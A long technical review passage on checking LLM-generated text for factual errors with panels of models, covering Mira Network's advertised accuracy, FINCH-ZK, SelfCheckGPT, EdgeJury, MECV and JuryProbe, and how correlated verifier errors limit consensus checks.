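Naik's result also serves as advertising for Mira Network, which sells verification by several models. Its system splits a text into claims, rewrites them as multiple-choice questions and sends them to models run by independent operators, who are paid in Mira's own cryptocurrency.

The cryptocurrency exchange Binance published a report on Mira in September 2025, when it listed the currency. The report advertises accuracy of at least 95%, and 96% in one place, with error rates falling from about 27% to less than 5%. These match Naik's error rates of 26.9% before checking and 4.4% among accepted items. The report lists Naik's paper as Mira's core research and cites no other measurement of accuracy, so the advertised figures very probably come from the 78 exam questions.

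Naik's paper gives no affiliation, but Naik is a co-founder of Mira, according to CoinDesk, and its chief operating officer, according to Coinone's *미라 네트워크(MIRA)* (2025), a disclosure sheet from a South Korean exchange. The sheet lists Karan Sirdesai as chief executive and Sidhartha Doddipalli as chief technology officer. Naik thanks both for their advice in the paper.

Some of the advertised results are better than those in the study. In its report, Binance promises "error-free" output and a 90% cut in errors, while Naik's panel accepted two wrong items and had an error rate 84% lower than the original. Binance also credits Mira with an 84% reduction in errors at Learnrite, which produces practice questions for the same Indian exam. The matching exam and percentage suggest that this is Naik's result, though Binance doesn't say so. In *Trustless AI* (2025), a blog post announcing a partnership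 with Mira, the computing company io.net puts accuracy for Mira's clients at 97% to 98%, higher than any accuracy figure in Naik's study.

Even the 95.6% figure doesn't describe the service Mira sells. Naik tested ready-made questions, so the figure leaves out errors from splitting a text or rewriting its claims. It also covers only the 58% of items the panel accepted, while the advertising compares it with the accuracy of ordinary models on everything they produce.

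Mira Network's press release *Mira Reaches Major Milestone* (2025) reports 2.5 million users and two billion tokens processed a day across the applications built on its network, but gives no accuracy figure. At the time, Mira's chat application Klok did not yet have its verification features.

At least one other commercial network has published a larger test. Chainlink's *Empirical Evidence in AI Oracle Development* tests an AI system that had to determine 1,660 betting outcomes for use on a blockchain. Each outcome is a single event with a recorded result, so determining it is a simpler task than checking the claims in a generated text.

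Mira's payment rules could also make its panels less independent. Operators earn rewards when their verdicts match the consensus and can lose their deposits when they don't. An operator whose model is right when the others are wrong therefore risks a penalty, so the safest choice is to run the same model as everyone else.

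## Comparing a text with other models' answers and correcting it: FINCH-ZK and MECV

Open-ended text, unlike Naik's exam questions, has no fixed options to vote on. A checker can instead ask several other models the original question and compare each sentence of the text with their answers. FINCH-ZK, a system from Amazon, does this without outside sources, then rewrites the sentences that fail. MECV, a more recent system for news summaries, has two verifiers judge each claim against an article and search results before it rewrites anything.

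### Errors that a model repeats

FINCH-ZK extends the method of *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023), which compares a model's text with more answers from the same model. In that study, GPT-3 wrote 238 Wikipedia-style passages, most of them about people, and then 20 more versions of each. A language model checked whether each new version supported each sentence of the original, and a sentence's score was the share of versions that did not support it. The method assumes that facts a model has learned recur across its answers, while details it makes up change from one answer to the next.

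With 20 extra versions from the model, the average scores of whole passages had a correlation of 0.78 with human ratings, where 1 would be a perfect match. With only four, it was still 0.76. The correlation rose to 0.86 when Manakul and colleagues replaced the extra versions with the opening paragraph of the Wikipedia article.

A model can also make the same mistake every time. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call this a self-consistent error. They count an error as self-consistent only if the model's standard answer is wrong and 15 further answers, drawn with some randomness, all mean the same thing. On science questions, larger Qwen and Llama models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more.

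Tan and colleagues used AUROC to measure how well detectors find both kinds of error. AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing scores 0.5. Semantic entropy, which measures how widely a model's repeated answers spread over different meanings, scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on inconsistent errors and between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent ones. The low scores follow almost from the definition, since a self-consistent error has no spread to measure. More surprisingly, classifiers trained on the model's internal activations also did worse on self-consistent errors, scoring 0.75 to 0.86, compared with 0.86 to 0.96 on inconsistent ones.

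Ganesh and Shokri (2026) conclude in *Rethinking Hallucinations* that detection methods in general measure whether a model is consistent, not whether it is correct. In *BEACON* (2026), a SelfCheckGPT-style check reached an AUROC of only 0.58 on 7,617 examples from seven benchmarks.

Other models often don't share the error. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. This figure comes from a single pair of models, one five times the size of the other, and two models of similar strength may well share more errors.

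*Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations* (Till, Smeaton and colleagues, 2025) compared teams drawn from 15 models with their individual members, allowing about 40 answers per question in either case. On average, across 586 teams of strong, evenly matched models, a team's majority answer was 3.7% more accurate than its median member's, and disagreement within the team was 5.6% better at exposing wrong answers. Compared with the best member, the gains were only 1.3% and 1.8%, so a mixed team is mostly useful as protection against picking the wrong model. The advantage over the best member was more reliable in stronger teams, perhaps because strong models make more consistent mistakes, which repeated answers from the same model can't reveal.

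### How FINCH-ZK scores a sentence

*Zero-knowledge LLM hallucination detection and mitigation through fine-grained cross-model consistency* (Goel, Schwartz and Qi, 2025) introduces FINCH-ZK, which varies both the model and the question, as *SAC3* (2023) did. FINCH-ZK uses seven versions of each prompt. One is the original, one asks for step-by-step reasoning, and one asks for at least 1,000 words. For the other four, a language model rephrases the prompt, adds sentences before or after it, or breaks it into smaller questions.

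The system collects ten answers by cycling through these versions and four models: Claude 4 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1. Two of the four are Claude models, so four to six of the ten answers come from the same developer.

FINCH-ZK then splits the text into blocks, which are simply sentences. A judge model compares each block with each answer, and it also sees the prompt and the full text, so it can tell what a pronoun refers to. It gives one of three labels:

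| Label | Meaning | Value | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | The block agrees with the answer | 0 | 2 |
| Neutral | The answer contains too little on the subject | 0.5 | 1 |
| Contradiction | The block conflicts with the answer | 1 | 4 |

The block's score is the weighted average of the values. A block counts as accurate if its score is at most 0.33, as a contradiction if it is at least 0.67, and as neutral otherwise. The whole text counts as non-factual if even one block is a contradiction.

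Take the false sentence about the Suez Canal, "Ships pass through three locks on the way." Suppose that three of the ten answers mention that the canal has no locks, one makes the same mistake as the text, and six don't mention locks at all. The score is

(3 × 4 × 1 + 1 × 2 × 0 + 6 × 1 × 0.5) / (3 × 4 + 1 × 2 + 6 × 1) = 15 / 20 = 0.75,

so the block is a contradiction. With equal weights the score would be 0.6, and the block would only be neutral. The weights let a few answers that address the point outvote many that don't.

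If none of the ten answers mentions a detail, its score is 0.5, which is neutral, even if the detail is true. A block counts as accurate if at least three answers support it and the rest don't address it, and as inaccurate if at least two contradict it and the rest don't address it. If all ten answers address the block, six must contradict it for it to count as inaccurate, because an even split gives 0.667, just under the limit.

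FINCH-ZK collects ten answers, but a single verifier, by default the small model Claude 3 Haiku, makes all the comparisons, producing 110 labels for an 11-sentence text. If Haiku tends to miss wrong dates, it will miss them in all ten comparisons, however varied the answers are.

### What changes the number of errors caught

Goel and colleagues tested FINCH-ZK on FELM, a collection of 847 ChatGPT answers on subjects from general knowledge to mathematics. People had labeled the 4,425 segments of these answers as right or wrong. FINCH-ZK's F1 for detecting errors was 49.2% for sentences and 65.1% for whole responses. SelfCheckGPT scored 46.8% and 62.0%, and GPT-4 with retrieved reference material scored 48.3% and 56.9%.

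FINCH-ZK caught 53.1% of the wrong sentences, and only 45.8% of the sentences it flagged were wrong.

The comparison with SelfCheckGPT measures the benefit of using several outside models instead of one. ChatGPT wrote the texts, but Goel and colleagues drew SelfCheckGPT's extra answers from Claude 4 Sonnet, so neither method had ChatGPT check itself. The test therefore can't show whether outside models catch the errors that ChatGPT would repeat.

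The next table shows how detection performance varied when Goel and colleagues changed one part of the system at a time. The false acceptance and false rejection rates are calculated from the recall and balanced accuracy they report.

| Configuration | False sentences accepted | Correct sentences rejected | Sentence F1 | Response F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default: ten answers, four models, Haiku as judge | 46.9% | 13.5% | 49.2% | 65.1% |
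| Three answers | 48.0% | 13.2% | 48.8% | 64.6% |
| Five answers | 40.5% | 17.1% | 50.0% | 66.7% |
| Twenty answers | 45.5% | 12.7% | 51.0% | 64.5% |
| All answers from Claude 4 Sonnet | 44.7% | 15.7% | 48.5% | 62.0% |
| Haiku judges the whole response at once | – | – | – | 46.5% |
| Haiku judges all sentences in one batch | 27.8% | 26.4% | 49.1% | 71.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout as judge | 18.6% | 26.8% | 53.3% | 76.3% |
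| Claude 4 Sonnet as judge, in batches | 13.3% | 26.5% | 56.1% | 74.3% |

The number of answers made little difference. Increasing it from three to twenty raised sentence F1 by about two points and did not change response F1.

Using one answering model instead of four lowered response F1 by 3.1 points but sentence F1 by only 0.7 points. With one model, response F1 was 62.0%, the same as SelfCheckGPT's, so the reworded prompts did not improve it. They may account for most of the small gain on sentences. Adding more answering models improved detection for sentences but slightly lowered response F1, to 64.7% with two weaker models added and to 64.0% with a stronger one, although Goel and colleagues write that adding models improves detection.

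Haiku caught only 31.6% of the faulty responses when it judged each response as a whole, compared with 53.2% when it judged sentence by sentence. In a batch, the judge still labels each sentence separately, but it labels them all in one call per answer. Batching roughly halved the cost of detection. It also made Haiku much stricter, so it missed fewer errors but rejected twice as many correct sentences.

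The choice of judge had by far the largest effect. Replacing Haiku with Llama 4 Scout reduced the share of false sentences accepted from 46.9% to 18.6%, and Claude 4 Sonnet reduced it to 13.3%. Both rejected about twice as many correct sentences as Haiku, so part of the change came from their being stricter. But balanced accuracy also rose, from 69.8% with Haiku to 77.3% with Llama 4 Scout and 80.1% with Claude 4 Sonnet. The ten answers evidently contained signs of many errors that Haiku missed.

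This suggests that a panel would benefit more from using different models as judges than from using different models to supply the answers, as FINCH-ZK does. Goel and colleagues tried several judges but never had two of them vote on the same comparison, so their results don't settle the question.

### One contradiction against three supports

*EdgeJury* (Kumar, 2026) uses a stricter rule to compare claims with other answers. Four small models answer a question and review one another's answers anonymously. A "chairman" model then writes the final answer, and a single verifier splits it into claims and compares each claim with the four original answers. The label is "contradicted" if any answer contradicts the claim, however many support it; "consistent" if at least three answers support it and none contradicts it; and "uncertain" otherwise.

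Suppose three answers support a claim and one contradicts it. EdgeJury labels the claim contradicted, so, like a unanimity rule, it lets one bad answer overrule three good ones. FINCH-ZK's weights would give the claim a score of 4 / (4 + 6) = 0.40, which is neutral.

The rule rarely applied, because the verifier labeled 91.3% of claims consistent and only 2.6% contradicted. Agreement was high partly because the chairman writes the final answer from the same four answers that later serve as evidence. Those answers are also not very independent. Two come from copies of Llama 3.1 8B with different instructions and a third from a smaller Llama model, so the three answers needed to support a claim can all come from one model family.

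Kumar reports a precision of 94.2% for the "consistent" label. To measure this, a person read 200 claims and the four answers, and decided whether the answers agreed with each claim. The precision is the share of "consistent" labels that matched the person's judgment. It doesn't measure how many of those claims were true, so a misconception that all four models share would count as a success.

A second result does measure whether answers were true. On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions, EdgeJury was right 76.2% of the time overall. It was right 88.7% of the time when every claim was labelled consistent, which was the case for 85.4% of questions. These figures imply that only about 3% of the remaining answers were right, or three or four out of 119, which is worse than random guessing among five options. Either the labels are extraordinarily good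 at finding wrong answers or the figures don't come from the same run, so the 88.7% needs confirmation.

### Whether correction improves the text

FINCH-ZK corrects a text in two passes, normally using the model that wrote it. In the first, the model uses a short summary of the conflicts to rewrite every block that scored as neutral or contradicted, including true details that the ten answers happened not to mention. In the second, FINCH-ZK gives the model the whole text and the other answers, and asks for an improved version.

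Goel and colleagues illustrate this with a biography of the computer scientist Leslie Lamport. The first pass corrected only the one error the system had found, changing the university that awarded Lamport's doctorate from Berkeley to Brandeis. The second pass rewrote the biography throughout and added an exact birth date, a bachelor's degree, two pieces of software and several prizes, all of which need checking in turn.

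The main test of correction used GPQA-diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Correction raised Claude 4 Sonnet's accuracy from 71.7% to 75.8%, a net gain of eight questions, and Llama 4 Maverick's from 68.2% to 76.8%, a net gain of 17. This was somewhat better than a majority vote over answers from the same models, which reached 71.2% and 73.7%.

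Diversity mattered more here than in detection. When all ten comparison answers came from Claude 4 Sonnet itself, its accuracy stayed at 71.7%. This is the fairer test of outside models, because the text and the comparison answers actually came from the same model. The number of answers also mattered: accuracy was 69.7% with three, which is lower than before correction, and 78.8% with twenty. With 198 questions, each percentage point is only about two questions, so the exact order of such results is uncertain. Still, the drop with three answers shows that correction can do net harm.

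Goel and colleagues also had a language model judge each full response against the explanation that comes with the question. A response that chooses the wrong option should fail this test, so the pass rate should not exceed answer accuracy. Of Claude's corrected responses, 59.1% passed and 75.8% had the right answer. Of Llama's, 90.9% passed but only 76.8% had the right answer, so at least 28 of its 198 responses must have passed with the wrong option.

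The correcting model probably explains this. When Llama 4 Maverick replaced Claude as the corrector of Claude's responses, the pass rate rose from 59.1% to 90.4%, while answer accuracy fell from 75.8% to 74.8%. Goel and colleagues suggest that a second model can remove biases that the first would repeat. But Llama did equally well when it corrected its own responses, so using a different model can't be the reason. Something about how Llama rewrites responses seems to satisfy the judge. For example, Llama may leave out reasoning steps that the judge could fault. A rise of 30 to 50 points in the pass rate is weak evidence of better accuracy when the number of right answers hardly changes.

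Three people also compared 50 of Claude's answers to general questions before and after correction, without knowing which was which, and preferred the corrected version in 42 cases. The corrected answers were 50% longer, and the raters praised their completeness as well as their accuracy, so the preference doesn't measure how many errors were removed. This test used only three comparison answers and batch judging to save money. The default system costs about 39 cents per GPQA question, 40 times as much as generating the answer.

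### MECV: two verifiers and three kinds of evidence

Xie and Ni (2026), in *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization*, use a diverse set of verifiers instead and give them outside evidence. Their system, MECV (Multi-source Evidence Consensus Verification), first uses Alibaba's Qwen-Plus to split a news summary into at most ten claims and write a search query for each. The evidence for each claim is the first 2,000 characters of the news article, the opening summaries of three Wikipedia articles and five web search snippets.

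GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-Chat then each read all of this and score how strongly it contradicts the claim, from 0 to 1. MECV flags the claim if the average score is above 0.5. Qwen-Plus drafts a correction for each flagged claim and rewrites the summary, changing as few words as possible. The process repeats until no claim scores above 0.5, up to a maximum of three times.

Xie and Ni keep Qwen-Plus off the jury so that no model judges claims it has worded itself. The averaging rule makes it difficult to reject a claim. If one verifier is certain that the evidence contradicts a claim and the other finds full support, the average is exactly 0.5 and the claim passes, whereas EdgeJury's rule would reject it. Each verifier also receives the three kinds of evidence as one text and gives one number for all of them. MECV therefore never measures agreement between sources, although Xie and Ni present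 such agreement as a useful warning sign.

The MECV paper tests the method on 100 summaries from SummEdits, a benchmark in which small edits, such as a changed name, date or number, make faithful summaries false. For the scores in the table, a separate model estimated how much each summary contradicts or confirms the human-written reference, and Qwen-Plus rated factuality. All scores run from 0 to 100.

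| | Contradiction, before → after | Confirmation, before → after | Factuality, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43 faithful summaries | 2 → 2 | 84 → 84 | 99 → 99 |
| 57 summaries with errors | 72 → 69 | 21 → 25 | 67 → 69 |

MECV left all 43 faithful summaries unchanged. This is a good result for a system that rewrites text, although with 43 cases the true rate of harmful edits could be as high as 8%.

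MECV also left most of the errors in place. Xie and Ni don't report how many summaries it corrected, but the scores allow an estimate. If a fully corrected summary scored like a faithful one, the fall in contradiction would correspond to about two corrected summaries out of 57, and the changes in the other two scores to about four. More than nine in ten false summaries would then have kept their errors, even though the verifiers were given the start of the article. A system that changes almost nothing will rarely damage correct text, so MECV's perfect record on faithful summaries is weaker evidence of good judgment than it seems.

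Xie and Ni mention versions with a single verifier and with fewer kinds of evidence but give no results for them, so their study doesn't show whether the second verifier or the extra sources helped. The only variation they report replaces Qwen-Plus with Llama 3.3 70B and keeps the same two verifiers. That version edited none of the 100 summaries. No score moved by more than two points, and Xie and Ni therefore call the system robust. But the scores could hardly move, because one version corrected only a handful of summaries and the other corrected none. The result shows that the choice of model for splitting and rewriting can determine whether the verifiers' work has any effect.

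The study's main comparison is with RARR, an earlier correction method that also searches for evidence and rewrites. MECV's factuality score is 82 and RARR's is 60. Xie and Ni took RARR's score from *Correcting Hallucinations in News Summaries* (Vladika, Soydemir and Matthes, 2025), which used 819 summaries and a different scoring set-up. In Xie and Ni's set-up, the summaries already scored 81 before any correction, so MECV contributed one point of its 22-point lead. The edit distances aren't comparable either, because Xie and Ni compared the corrected summary with the uncorrected one, while Vladika and colleagues compared it with the human-written reference.

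Human ratings were more favorable than the automatic scores. Three raters scored 50 summaries before and after correction, and average factual reliability rose from 3.72 to 4.08 on a five-point scale. The automatic scores imply that only one or two summaries in a sample of that size were corrected, but a rise of 0.36 requires at least five to go from the lowest rating to the highest, or many more to improve by less. Either MECV edited this sample much more heavily or the raters gave different scores to identical texts.

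Bolder correction has drawbacks too. When Vladika and colleagues gave RARR the original article, its output had an average contradiction score of 19, compared with 40 for MECV's output across all 100 summaries. But RARR's confirmation score was also slightly lower, at 47 compared with 50, so many of its rewritten summaries neither contradicted nor confirmed the reference. The comparison is rough because the samples differ.

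Chain-of-Verification, another method that Vladika and colleagues tested, rewrote far more. One summary wrongly named biologists instead of astronomers as the users of the James Webb Space Telescope. The method detected the error, but instead of changing the word, it produced a paragraph about the telescope's purpose, including the statement that it "cannot be used for biological observations."

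## The same three verifiers with and without a source: JuryProbe

In *JuryProbe*, Zhou and Lin (2026) compared the same panel's verdicts with and without a source, which the MECV study did not do. The panel consists of three small open models: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. Each model first judged a claim from memory, answering only "true" or "false," and then judged it again with a trusted reference provided.

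The claims come from FEVER, a public collection of short statements based on Wikipedia. Zhou and Lin took statements that Wikipedia supports and made false versions of them in two ways. Number corruptions change a date, count or quantity, as in "Pacific Rim was released July 14, 2013," when the correct date was July 12. Entity corruptions replace a name with a plausible alternative, such as a claim that Elton John received an award that went to Bruce Springsteen. Each set contains 300 true and 300 false claims, and Zhou and Lin finalized both sets before running any verifier.

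To test acceptance rules, JuryProbe randomly split each set into two halves, each with 150 true and 150 false claims. It measured the panel's errors on the calibration half and tried the rules on the deployment half. The rates for each rule are averages over ten such splits.

### Two measures of shared mistakes

Both of JuryProbe's measures use only the false claims. Let *p*ⱼ be the miss rate of verifier *j*, the share of false claims it accepts, and let *p*ⱼₖ be the share that verifiers *j* and *k* both accept. The correlation of their missed errors is

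ρⱼₖ = (*p*ⱼₖ − *p*ⱼ*p*ₖ) / √(*p*ⱼ(1 − *p*ⱼ) × *p*ₖ(1 − *p*ₖ)).

The correlation between two verifiers' misses is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if both verifiers miss exactly the same claims. The panel's correlation is the average over its three pairs of verifiers.

The second measure, false-consensus lift, compares the share of false claims that all three verifiers accept, *q*, with the share expected from independent errors:

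*L* = *q* / (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃).

Suppose three verifiers accept 40%, 30% and 50% of 300 false claims. If their errors were independent, all three would accept 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 6% of the claims, or 18. If all three actually accept the same 45 claims, *q* is 15% and the lift is 15% / 6% = 2.5.

Now suppose that each verifier misses only 10% of false claims. If their errors were independent, all three would accept 0.1% of false claims, which is less than one in 300. If all three accept the same three false claims out of 300, the lift is 10. This is four times as high as in the first case, even though the panel unanimously accepts only a fifteenth as many false claims, because lift measures only how far off the independence calculation is.

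Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the exact relation for two verifiers. The share of false claims that both accept is

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

If two verifiers have the same miss rate *p*, dividing the probability that both miss by *p*² gives a lift of 1 + ρ(1 − *p*)/*p*. With a correlation ρ of 0.4, the lift is 1.6 at a miss rate of 40% and 4.6 at a miss rate of 10%. More accurate verifiers therefore have a higher lift even when their errors are no more correlated.

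### What the reference changed

The panel made far more unanimous mistakes without a source than independent errors would have produced:

| | Number corruptions | Entity corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of missed errors | 0.402 | 0.368 |
| False claims that all three accepted | 34 of 214 (15.9%) | 9 of 286 (3.1%) |
| Expected with independent errors | about 11 | about 0.5 |
| False-consensus lift | 3.13 | 18.13 |
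| False claims that all three accepted with a reference | 0 | 0 |

The correlations cover all 300 false claims in each set. For the lifts, Zhou and Lin counted only the false claims that GPT-4o rejected, to leave out errors that may be too hard for any model. With all 300 claims, the lifts were 2.69 and 13.19. In a third set, with changed attributes, the lift was 54.55, but that figure comes from a single claim.

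The filter also gives a rough idea of how much a stronger fourth verifier would have helped. The panel unanimously accepted 58 of the 300 false number claims, and GPT-4o missed 24 of those 58. It caught all nine entity errors that the panel had unanimously accepted. If GPT-4o also worked from memory, as its 86 misses on number corruptions suggest, adding it to the panel would still have left those 24 number errors unanimously accepted.

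With references, the panel's majority accepted every true claim and no false one in either set. But the references made the task much easier. In the examples Zhou and Lin print, the reference repeats the claim word for word except for the altered detail, so a verifier only has to compare two short sentences. As in any grounded check, the verifiers were also judging whether the reference supported the claim rather than whether the claim was true.

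SciFact, a collection of claims about scientific findings, is a better test because its references are abstracts of published papers, not edited copies of the claims. Without a source, the three verifiers unanimously accepted 10 of 190 false claims. With the abstract, they unanimously accepted none, and their individual miss rates fell from 23%, 10% and 43% to 6%, 2% and 6%. The correlation of their errors fell from 0.312 to 0.108. At miss rates this low, independent verifiers would almost never all miss the same claim among 190, so most of the benefit came from each verifier making fewer errors.

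### Why disagreement misses unanimous mistakes

A common way to reduce checking is to look up only the claims on which the verifiers disagree. Zhou and Lin compared this rule with six others. In their test, the same three verifiers check a claim by judging it again with a reference, and the majority of their new verdicts decides the result.

| Rule | False number claims accepted | True number claims accepted | Number claims checked | False entity claims accepted | True entity claims accepted | Entity claims checked |
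|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, no source | 42.7% | 58.1% | 0% | 11.9% | 63.9% | 0% |
| Unanimity, no source | 20.1% | 27.3% | 0% | 3.5% | 39.4% | 0% |
| Check disputed claims | 20.1% | 76.2% | 47% | 3.5% | 84.1% | 34% |
| Check randomly chosen claims | 21.2% | 79.2% | 50% | 7.4% | 77.6% | 38% |
| Check every accepted claim | 0% | 58.1% | 50% | 0% | 63.9% | 38% |
| JuryProbe's rule | 0% | 58.1% | 50% | 0% | 63.9% | 38% |
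| Check every claim | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Without a source, the panel was barely useful for checking numbers. Half of the claims were true, compared with 57.6% of those the majority accepted. Requiring unanimity cut true and false acceptances by the same proportion, so factual precision stayed at 57.6%. On entities, unanimity raised precision from 84% to 92%.

Checking only disputed claims left exactly as many false acceptances as unanimity did, because the system never looks up a false claim that all three verifiers accept. References settled every disputed claim correctly, but the 20.1% of false number claims that the panel had accepted unanimously remained accepted. The system doesn't look up unanimous rejections either, so 23.8% of true number claims were still rejected. For number errors, disagreement was hardly a better guide than chance, because checking a random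 half of the claims left almost the same share of false ones.

Disagreement between two verifiers exposes fewer errors when their misses are correlated. Gorbett and colleagues give the share of the better verifier's errors that a second verifier exposes as 1 − *b*/*m*, where *b* is the share of false claims that both accept and *m* is the lower miss rate. If two verifiers miss 30% and 40% of false claims independently, 12% of false claims get past both, and disagreement exposes 60% of the better one's errors. If their misses have a correlation of 0.4, 21% get past both, and disagreement exposes only 30%.

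Stronger models from different developers also make unanimous mistakes. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models from different families all gave a wrong answer to 6 of the 198 GPQA questions. Four of the six errors came from a convention or assumption that the models shared. On one question, all four models gave an energy per mole when the answer key had it per gram. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) points out that systems that consult a second model only when the first is unsure also can't repair an error that both models make.

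### What the routing rule adds

JuryProbe examines a panel once, before deployment, and flags it if the calibration claims show a correlation above 0.15, a lift above 1.5 and a *p*-value below 0.05. To compute the *p*-value, JuryProbe shuffles each verifier's misses among the false claims 3,000 times, keeping each verifier's number of misses the same. The *p*-value is the share of shuffles that produce at least as many unanimous misses as the real panel.

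If the panel has no flag, its majority decision stands. If it has one, the rule works as follows:

1. A claim that the majority rejects from memory stays rejected.
2. The same three verifiers judge a claim that the majority accepts again, this time with a reference.
3. The system accepts the claim only if the majority accepts it again.

Once a panel is flagged, the rule checks every accepted claim regardless of the correlation or the lift, so the two rows in the table are identical. Zhou and Lin confirmed the match in all 34 flagged splits where they ran both rules. The references therefore account for the whole drop in false acceptance, and the two measures only determine whether to use them.

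The measures are worth computing only if they leave a panel unflagged when checking isn't needed. Across eight sets of claims, JuryProbe flagged at least eight splits out of ten in six sets, and six out of ten in a set with obviously wrong numbers. The only set it never flagged was artificial, and each false claim in it contained a contradiction such as an impossible order of dates. On that set, JuryProbe avoided looking up 28% of the claims, and false acceptance was 1.3% instead of 0.9%. Zhou and Lin acknowledge that they haven't shown when a panel can safely go without references on natural claims.

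Some of the flags may be unnecessary. On CREAK, a set of commonsense claims, the panel accepted only 2.9% of false claims and 76.7% of true ones without a source, yet JuryProbe flagged it in eight of ten splits. JuryProbe can also fail to flag a panel that accepts many false claims. If three verifiers each miss 60% of false claims independently, their correlation is 0 and their lift is 1, so they get no flag, although their majority accepts 64.8% of false claims. A designer who wants to know how many false claims get through can measure the false acceptance rate directly on the same labeled calibration claims.

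The flag can also go out of date. Zhou and Lin calibrated the panel on the self-contradictory claims, which did not trigger the flag, and then replaced the false claims with number corruptions. False acceptance rose from 1.3% to 42.9%. A new labeled sample with 95 false claims revealed the change in all ten splits. But when entity corruptions made up only a tenth of the false claims, a sample of that size triggered the flag in only three splits.

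Gorbett and colleagues found a way to detect some shared errors without labels. They gave two models a claim and its opposite, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "larger." If both models accept both sentences, they must share at least one error. After the researchers adjusted for the models' tendency to answer yes, the method exposed 30% to 78% of the false claims that both models accepted, depending on the dataset. It misses cases where both models accept the false sentence and reject the true one.

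JuryProbe has no formal guarantee. Its three thresholds are fixed numbers that Zhou and Lin chose after looking at early results on number corruptions, and a user can't set a maximum false acceptance rate, such as 2%. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) comes closer to offering such a limit, for a single verifier. Its system searches the web only when the verifier is unsure, and abstains if the verifier is still unsure afterward. It uses labeled examples to set both confidence thresholds so that the error rate among accepted verdicts stays below a chosen level with high probability, provided that new claims resemble the examples.

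### Lost claims, retrieved references and larger models

JuryProbe's rule never reconsiders a rejection, so 41.9% of true number claims and 36.1% of true entity claims stayed rejected, although the references would have confirmed all of them. Roughly three in ten of the claims the rule rejected were true. Checking every claim against a reference would have avoided this, so the rule makes sense only if references are expensive. By Zhou and Lin's estimate for number claims, a reference must cost more than 42% of the value of accepting a true claim, but less than 42% of the harm of accepting a false one. The model calls cost about a thousandth of a cent per claim.

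On SciFact, Zhou and Lin also tested the system with references it had to find itself. A search tool that ranks sentences by the words they share with the claim supplied either one or three sentences from scientific abstracts.

| Reference for accepted claims | False claims accepted | True claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.1% | 59.5% |
| Full abstract, supplied | 1.6% | 50.5% |
| Key sentences, supplied | 2.6% | 47.9% |
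| One retrieved sentence | 1.6% | 29.5% |
| Three retrieved sentences | 2.1% | 32.6% |

The search worked poorly, finding annotated evidence for only 43.7% of the false claims even when it retrieved three sentences. False acceptance stayed low because the verifiers rejected most claims, including many true ones, when the retrieved sentences were unrelated to them. Of the 113 true claims that the majority had accepted from memory, 96 passed the check against the full abstract, but only 62 passed against three retrieved sentences. A search that finds almost nothing can therefore still produce a low false acceptance rate.

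References did not help with every kind of error. When the panel checked all of the self-contradictory claims against a reference, it accepted 42 of the 300 false ones (14%), compared with about 1% when it judged them from memory. The references didn't mention the added contradictions, and the verifiers had to judge only whether each claim was consistent with its reference. JuryProbe's rule avoids this problem because a reference check can overturn an acceptance but never a rejection.

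Larger models didn't remove the shared errors either. A panel of Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen-2.5-72B and Gemma-2-27B accepted 44 of the 190 false SciFact claims by majority and 21 unanimously, compared with 40 and 10 for the small panel. The larger models also accepted more true claims, 139 instead of 113, and full abstracts cut their false acceptances to two. All six models are well behind the best current ones, so these rates are weak evidence about a panel of frontier models. The corruptions are also artificial, and a language model's own errors may be harder or easier to spot than a swapped name.

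### Errors in the search and errors in the verdict

When a grounded verifier is wrong, either it lacked the right evidence or it misjudged the evidence it had. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) separated these two causes by following the evidence from search to verdict. One verifier, Qwen 3.5 with nine billion parameters, judged 293 claims twice. It first searched small collections of only the evidence that human annotators had selected, and then searched the full sources, which were 20.8 million Wikipedia passages and, for claims that had circulated in public, large archives of web pages.

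Accuracy fell from 81% to 62% on FEVER claims, from 74% to 57% on a harder version of FEVER, and from 65% to 36% on the public claims, which come from a benchmark called AVeriTeC. The next table covers the 228 claims that had evidence recorded by the annotators.

| Cause or circumstance of the error | Small collections | Full sources |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence missing from the collection | 0 | 37 |
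| Evidence in the collection but not found | 0 | 28 |
| Evidence found but not passed to the verifier | 2 | 3 |
| Technical failure | 4 | 2 |
| Wrong verdict with complete evidence | 56 | 20 |
| All errors | 62 | 90 |

With the small collections, nine in ten errors occurred after the search had succeeded, but with the full sources, three in four occurred when the evidence had a gap. The 20 errors in the last row may include more search failures, because for AVeriTeC in the full sources "complete" means only that the verifier received some passage from every cited page. The gaps also don't prove that the search caused the error, since other pages may contain the same facts.

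More searching did not raise accuracy on 714 further FEVER claims. A version that planned its own searches was right 54.2% of the time, compared with 55.7% for a single search, and it needed nearly nine model calls per claim instead of about one.

Some of the wrong verdicts on complete evidence came from the system's safeguards. One claim stated that Labor Day is incapable of honoring workers' contributions. The verifier correctly found in its reasoning that the evidence refuted this, but entered "supported" as its verdict. A validation rule found no supporting passage and changed the verdict to "not enough information," which was also wrong. With the small collections, such rules removed ten correct verdicts and produced five correct ones.

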